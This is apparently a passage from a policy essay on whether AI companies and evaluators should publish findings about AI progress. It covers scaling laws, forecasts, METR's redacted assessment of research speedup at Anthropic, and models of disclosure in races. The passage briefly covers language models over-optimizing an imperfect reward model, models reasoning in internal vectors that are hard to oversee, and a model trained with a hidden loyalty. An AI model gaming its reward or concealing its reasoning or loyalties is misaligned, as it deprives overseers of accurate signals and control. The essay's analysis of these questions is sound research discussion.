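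The best-known timeline model of the period was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how large a transformative model might be and scaling results to estimate how much training it would need, then estimated when somebody could afford to train it. The median estimate was around 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 two years later. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, several times slower than Ho and colleagues later estimated. Cotra therefore identified compute as a main driver of progress but probably put the date much too late.

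Shorter-term forecasts were also wrong. Chinchilla's MMLU score, for example, came about 15 months earlier than forecasters expected. They could have used scaling laws to estimate the loss for a given training budget, but not to predict how many exam questions a model with that loss would get right.

The published scaling laws helped forecasters, but only modestly. Without them, forecasters would still have had GPT-3 and compute trends, which outsiders can compile from the model and dataset sizes that developers report. The laws gave forecasters a way to combine the two, though the resulting forecasts included OpenAI's errors.

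### Predicting and measuring safety

If developers can predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, they have time to prepare safeguards. The clearest example is in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Besides the final loss, OpenAI's researchers predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But the same report shows that trends can reverse as models grow. Larger models had been worse than smaller ones at judging whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, until GPT-4 did better.

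Safety researchers have fitted similar curves to failures. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI studied what happens when RLHF pushes too hard against an imperfect reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then trained language models against the imitations and tracked the score from the original:

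true score = d(α − β ln d).

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score rises and then falls, even while the imitation's score keeps climbing. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.4 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d reaches 7.4. A larger reward model lowers β. If β is 0.4, the peak rises to 1.8 and comes later, when d is 4.5. A developer could use such a curve to judge when to stop training, though real human judgement is messier than a second model.

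Other research needs only models of different sizes. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. This was useful evidence that scale alone wouldn't fix every fault.

Publication made little difference to the GPT-4 and reward-model results, because OpenAI's staff would have had the scaling laws either way. Outside researchers gained a method to copy, but studies like *TruthfulQA* depended more on access to models of several sizes than on any formula.

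### Could companies have told governments privately?

In principle, OpenAI could have shared its scaling laws with officials but not with rivals. Governments accept confidential information about AI. Biden's order relied on reports to the Commerce Department, and California's large developers send their risk assessments to the state's emergency office.

In 2020, though, companies had hardly anyone in government to brief, because the British and American testing institutes weren't set up until 2023. An official told by a company that its products would soon be far more capable would also have struggled to tell a forecast from a sales pitch. Independent researchers can check a public claim, as DeepMind did when it corrected OpenAI's scaling rule. A government relying on OpenAI's private advice might have kept the wrong rule for longer.

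Private disclosure works better than publication for details about a particular model, now that some governments employ people who can test one. It is a poor basis for general legislation, because companies, academics and legislators all need to be able to debate the evidence.

### Did the charts mislead the public?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws show very poor returns to scale, although companies present them as proof that scaling works. Under OpenAI's 2020 formula, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The charts make this hard to see because both axes are logarithmic and OpenAI cropped them so that each line runs from one corner to the other. In the charts for o1, only the compute axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in score multiplies the compute needed by the same factor.

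Ord accepts that scaling has produced impressive models. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor, and each was clearly better. Ord thinks Sutskever and Amodei had good reason to be excited, because a large company could still afford training runs thousands of times bigger and the rewards might be enormous. But people often count a 70-fold increase in resources as part of the achievement, when it is a cost.

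The criticism applies more to the charts than to the paper, which printed its exponents. Loss is also a poor measure of what a model is worth, as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed, so the formulas don't show whether the returns are good. Secrecy wouldn't have made the public better informed, because companies would still have told investors that scale works, and Ord would have had no exponents to check that claim against.

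## What the record implies for publishing new findings about AI progress

The papers of 2017 to 2022 are already public, but AI companies and the groups that test their models still have to decide which new findings to publish. Many of these findings concern how fast AI is improving and how much AI research AI systems now do. A competitor would save months of experiments by reading some of them, but would learn almost nothing about building a better model from others.

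### What current findings give away

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurement of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a 40-hour week in about three years. METR tests finished models, so its results contain nothing about how to train them.

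OpenAI measures how much of its own research AI does. According to its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day by mid-August, and agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November and also covers how researchers spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. The heaviest users spent $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI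 agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Publishing a trend can reveal more than publishing a single measurement, even when the method stays secret. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed rivals that more reinforcement learning kept improving the model, and several companies soon had their own reasoning models.

A full recipe includes the method. In October 2025, researchers from Meta and several universities published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

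score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and B is 1, it scores 40% when C equals M and 52% with four times as much. They also described which training choices raise the ceiling and which only get the model there sooner. A developer could use that to choose a method from small runs before paying for a large one.

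| Finding | Publisher | What a rival learns | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizons | METR | How capable existing models are | Everything about training |
| AI's contribution to research | OpenAI | Which research tasks agents do well | How OpenAI trains the agents |
| Speed of progress at Anthropic | METR | That it has roughly doubled | Most of the best evidence |
| o1's compute curves | OpenAI | That more reinforcement learning keeps helping | Algorithm, data and model size |
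| Scaling laws for reinforcement learning | Meta and universities | The curve and the training choices behind it | Little that a user of the method would need |

### What the companies say about their policies

In 2023 Anthropic cited safety as its reason for rarely publishing work on capabilities, writing that it wanted to avoid advancing the rate of AI progress, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues. By October 2026 it was also giving other reasons for secrecy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some of its information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

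Anthropic still withholds its training methods, but it now publishes estimates of how much AI speeds up its research and lets an outside evaluator check them. OpenAI goes further in principle, arguing that the public can't have a meaningful say over AI without knowing how the most capable systems are developing inside the companies. It wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, though it says it will balance openness against security and proprietary information. Google DeepMind embargoes sensitive papers, which delays publication but doesn't rule it out.

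The companies have been more guarded about what outside evaluators may publish. In September 2026 Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that two people familiar with the talks told Reuters both companies were still seeking strict control until at least 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

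Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access similar to its employees'. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says there are six of them and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

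### A verdict without most of its evidence

The first large test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addresses how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is consistent with wanting either to slow the race or to win it.

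The number was still useful to outsiders. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, used it to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more compute. If faster progress in methods alone doubles the total, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Suppose compute used to supply half the progress. Then methods have to go from half a unit a year to one and a half, which is three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
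2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the required increase to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speedup. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and every step depends on a simple model of how research works. But nobody could have started the calculation from released models alone, which showed much weaker signs of acceleration. The result also surprised specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

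An outside evaluator can also correct a company's choice of words. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

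The redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup and its analysis of what might slow progress down again. Anyone outside METR and Anthropic who wants to know whether the pace will last therefore has to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz accepts the cuts as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

### The case for withholding by default

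In 2023, before any of these arrangements existed, Wasil and colleagues recommended that companies review the risks before publishing anything. A board of safety and security staff would go through a questionnaire about catastrophic risks for each paper or model. Companies would store sensitive findings in time-stamped private repositories.

They expected publication to have little effect on when powerful AI arrives, and worried more about who builds it and how close the competitors are. If 90% of the groups building AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous model, and a public paper helps careful and careless groups alike. If twenty laboratories are all within three months of the leader, each feels more pressure to skimp on safety. They also pointed out that publication can't be undone, whereas a company that withholds a finding can still publish it later.

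That last argument works well for a training method but less well for a warning, which loses its value if it comes out after the decision it should have informed. Keeping results private can also preserve mistakes. OpenAI's mistaken 2020 rule went uncorrected for 26 months even though it was public, and fewer people would have checked it if it had been private.

The time stamps would also make a publication's effect easier to estimate, because they would show how close other groups had been to the same finding. Researchers could use them to prove they were first without rushing to publish.

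### Can a bare measurement speed up rivals?

Publishing even an internal metric can help competitors. It may point them towards the right research direction, and a striking number helps their managers and investors justify spending more. Rivals could use OpenAI's breakdown by task, for example, to judge where they could hand work to agents now and where doing so would waste money. If a company also gives outsiders access to its unreleased models, rivals may be able to distil them.

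The usual reply is that the leading companies are already racing about as hard as they can and people in the industry know roughly what is happening, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from the public. For example, Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress was unaware of it.

How much a metric helps depends on whether it changes anyone's plans. The o1 charts changed plans because few companies had yet invested heavily in reinforcement learning for reasoning. A figure for how much AI helps with AI research probably changes less in 2026. OpenAI had announced its goal of an automated research intern in 2025, and Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock market filing that a dramatic acceleration might be imminent. A company that uses such a figure to attract investors has a weak case for withholding the details on the grounds that they would attract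 investors to its rivals.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, faced the same worry in 2023, when Cotra worked there and wanted to fund benchmarks and other studies of what language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected this to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater. The danger was the unilateralist's curse: when any one of many people can take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody. So Cotra asked 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm. Cotra (2023), in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, gives the answers of the 30 who replied:

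| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Cotra's 30 respondents included Christiano, Bostrom, Ord, Heim and Jared Kaplan of the scaling-laws paper, but none of these five let her publish their individual answers. Eleven respondents felt torn at first. Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but would have opposed paying for something like a $5 million training run on game environments. Nate Soares had no idea, because tests might give people a false sense of security and nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a model failed one.

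Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the opponents would have been 18 of 47, so the survey showed that Cotra wasn't overriding a majority of this group. It isn't evidence of how much benchmarks speed up AI, because Cotra assumed some acceleration in the email. Cotra also chose the recipients and wrote the summary of risks they received. Cotra disclosed being married to Christiano, whose organization was therefore not eligible for the money. The programme excluded projects to build more capable agents, but that restriction is hard to maintain, because finding out what a model can do often requires building a decent agent around it.

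### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

The survey covered the effect on AI progress as a whole. Publishing capabilities can also affect how carefully competitors behave, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modeled this effect mathematically. In their model, developers compete for a technology that gives the winner a large advantage, and each can move faster by cutting corners on safety. They compare races where nobody knows how capable any developer is, where each developer knows only its own capability, and where everyone knows every developer's capability.

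The result depends on how decisive a lead is. One standard formula for this (used here only as an illustration) gives a developer with capability a, facing a rival with capability b, a chance of winning of

a^k / (a^k + b^k),

where k is the decisiveness. If k is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. For a developer that is 10% ahead, the chance of winning is:

| Decisiveness (k) | Chance of winning |
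|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 50 | 99% |

Suppose two developers are level and one could get 10% ahead by skipping safety tests. If k is 1, skipping them would raise its chance of winning the race by two percentage points, which is hardly worth risking a disaster. If k is 50, it would be almost certain to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a lead matters. When leads matter little, all developers behave safely whatever they know. When leads matter somewhat more, private information is the most dangerous, because a developer may wrongly think it is behind and start cutting corners. Public information is the most dangerous only when small leads settle the outcome, because developers who learn they are nearly level then have the most to gain from a small edge.

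This supported openness in the early 2020s, when it was hard to predict which projects would work, but it is less reassuring if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) warns in a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* that on a steep enough curve, a small early lead can quickly become an overwhelming one, which amounts to a high k in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. But the model covers only the racers, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of disclosure hope for, which is that a government could see the same numbers and step in. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

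### Sharing everything under an agreement

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", released in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China first regulate advanced AI jointly, so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. Everyone could then see nearly everything that any AI researcher can see, including training code, scaling curves and model designs, and could run any experiment that company researchers can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. If one side disliked what it saw, the two could agree to ban it.

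Cotra finds this attractive after working on METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered written questions. METR had to show that each question bore on the risk of losing control of AI, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss them, and new considerations came up as soon as a wider group joined the discussion.

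METR asked the four companies whether their models could reason in internal vectors instead of English, and all four said they didn't use such designs. Four months later the press reported that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its thinking in internal vectors. The earlier answer may well have been true, but it didn't stay useful for long. Under Plan A, outsiders could have watched the change as OpenAI's researchers made it.

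Full openness would also make rules easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies would notice a breach, and it would make it harder for a company to train a model with a hidden loyalty to its owners. Cotra admits that the drawbacks are very large. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China, though it would keep its advantage in chips.

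A larger weakness is that if the agreement failed, every participant would keep what it had learned, and the race would restart with the competitors closer together. Complete sharing is therefore much safer after both sides have accepted limits they can verify than as a first step towards those limits. Cotra expects the world to settle for audits by outsiders and would like those audits to go as far as possible.

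### Questions to ask before publishing

The five publications suggest that a publisher should first find out who already knows a result, since Anthropic and DeepMind learned little from the RLHF papers. The publisher should also estimate how soon others would find it, because secrecy gains less if they would find it soon anyway. A method usually helps rivals more than a score does, though o1 shows that a trend can be enough to help them. The effect also depends on who would act on the finding. Few people acted on Baidu's scaling study, but legislators later acted on the link between compute and ability. Sharing findings privately is more practical than it was in 2020, because METR and national testing institutes can now read unpublished material.

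| Question | Time horizon of a released model | New way to make reinforcement learning three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Who already knows? | The developer, roughly | Perhaps nobody else |
| How soon would others find it? | Within weeks, by testing the model | Months, possibly years |
| Is it a method? | No | Yes |
| Who would act on it? | Forecasters, officials, some investors | Mainly rival developers |
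| Would private sharing do? | No, since the public debate needs it | Largely |

Publishing the time horizon is easy to justify. The evaluator should keep some of the test tasks private so that developers can't train on them. Results for unreleased models need more thought, because rivals can infer from an unexpectedly high score that something new works. But warnings are also most valuable for unreleased models, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. Publishing the score without the technique behind it seems the best compromise.

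The recipe should stay private at first. At the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, a threefold gain equals about nine months of growth in compute, so secrecy would hold rivals back by nine months at most. Secrecy protects little once another group publishes something equivalent. That was probably already the case when the paper on scaling laws for reinforcement learning came out in 2025. By then OpenAI had shown the trend, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had published working methods, so the paper mostly helped universities and smaller companies.

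A company with such a recipe can still tell an evaluator how large the gain is and let the evaluator publish the figure. If a model now improves three times as fast for the same compute, officials need to know that, but they can prepare for it without knowing how the recipe works. The evaluator must also be free to report that the company has removed something important, or readers will assume the report is complete.
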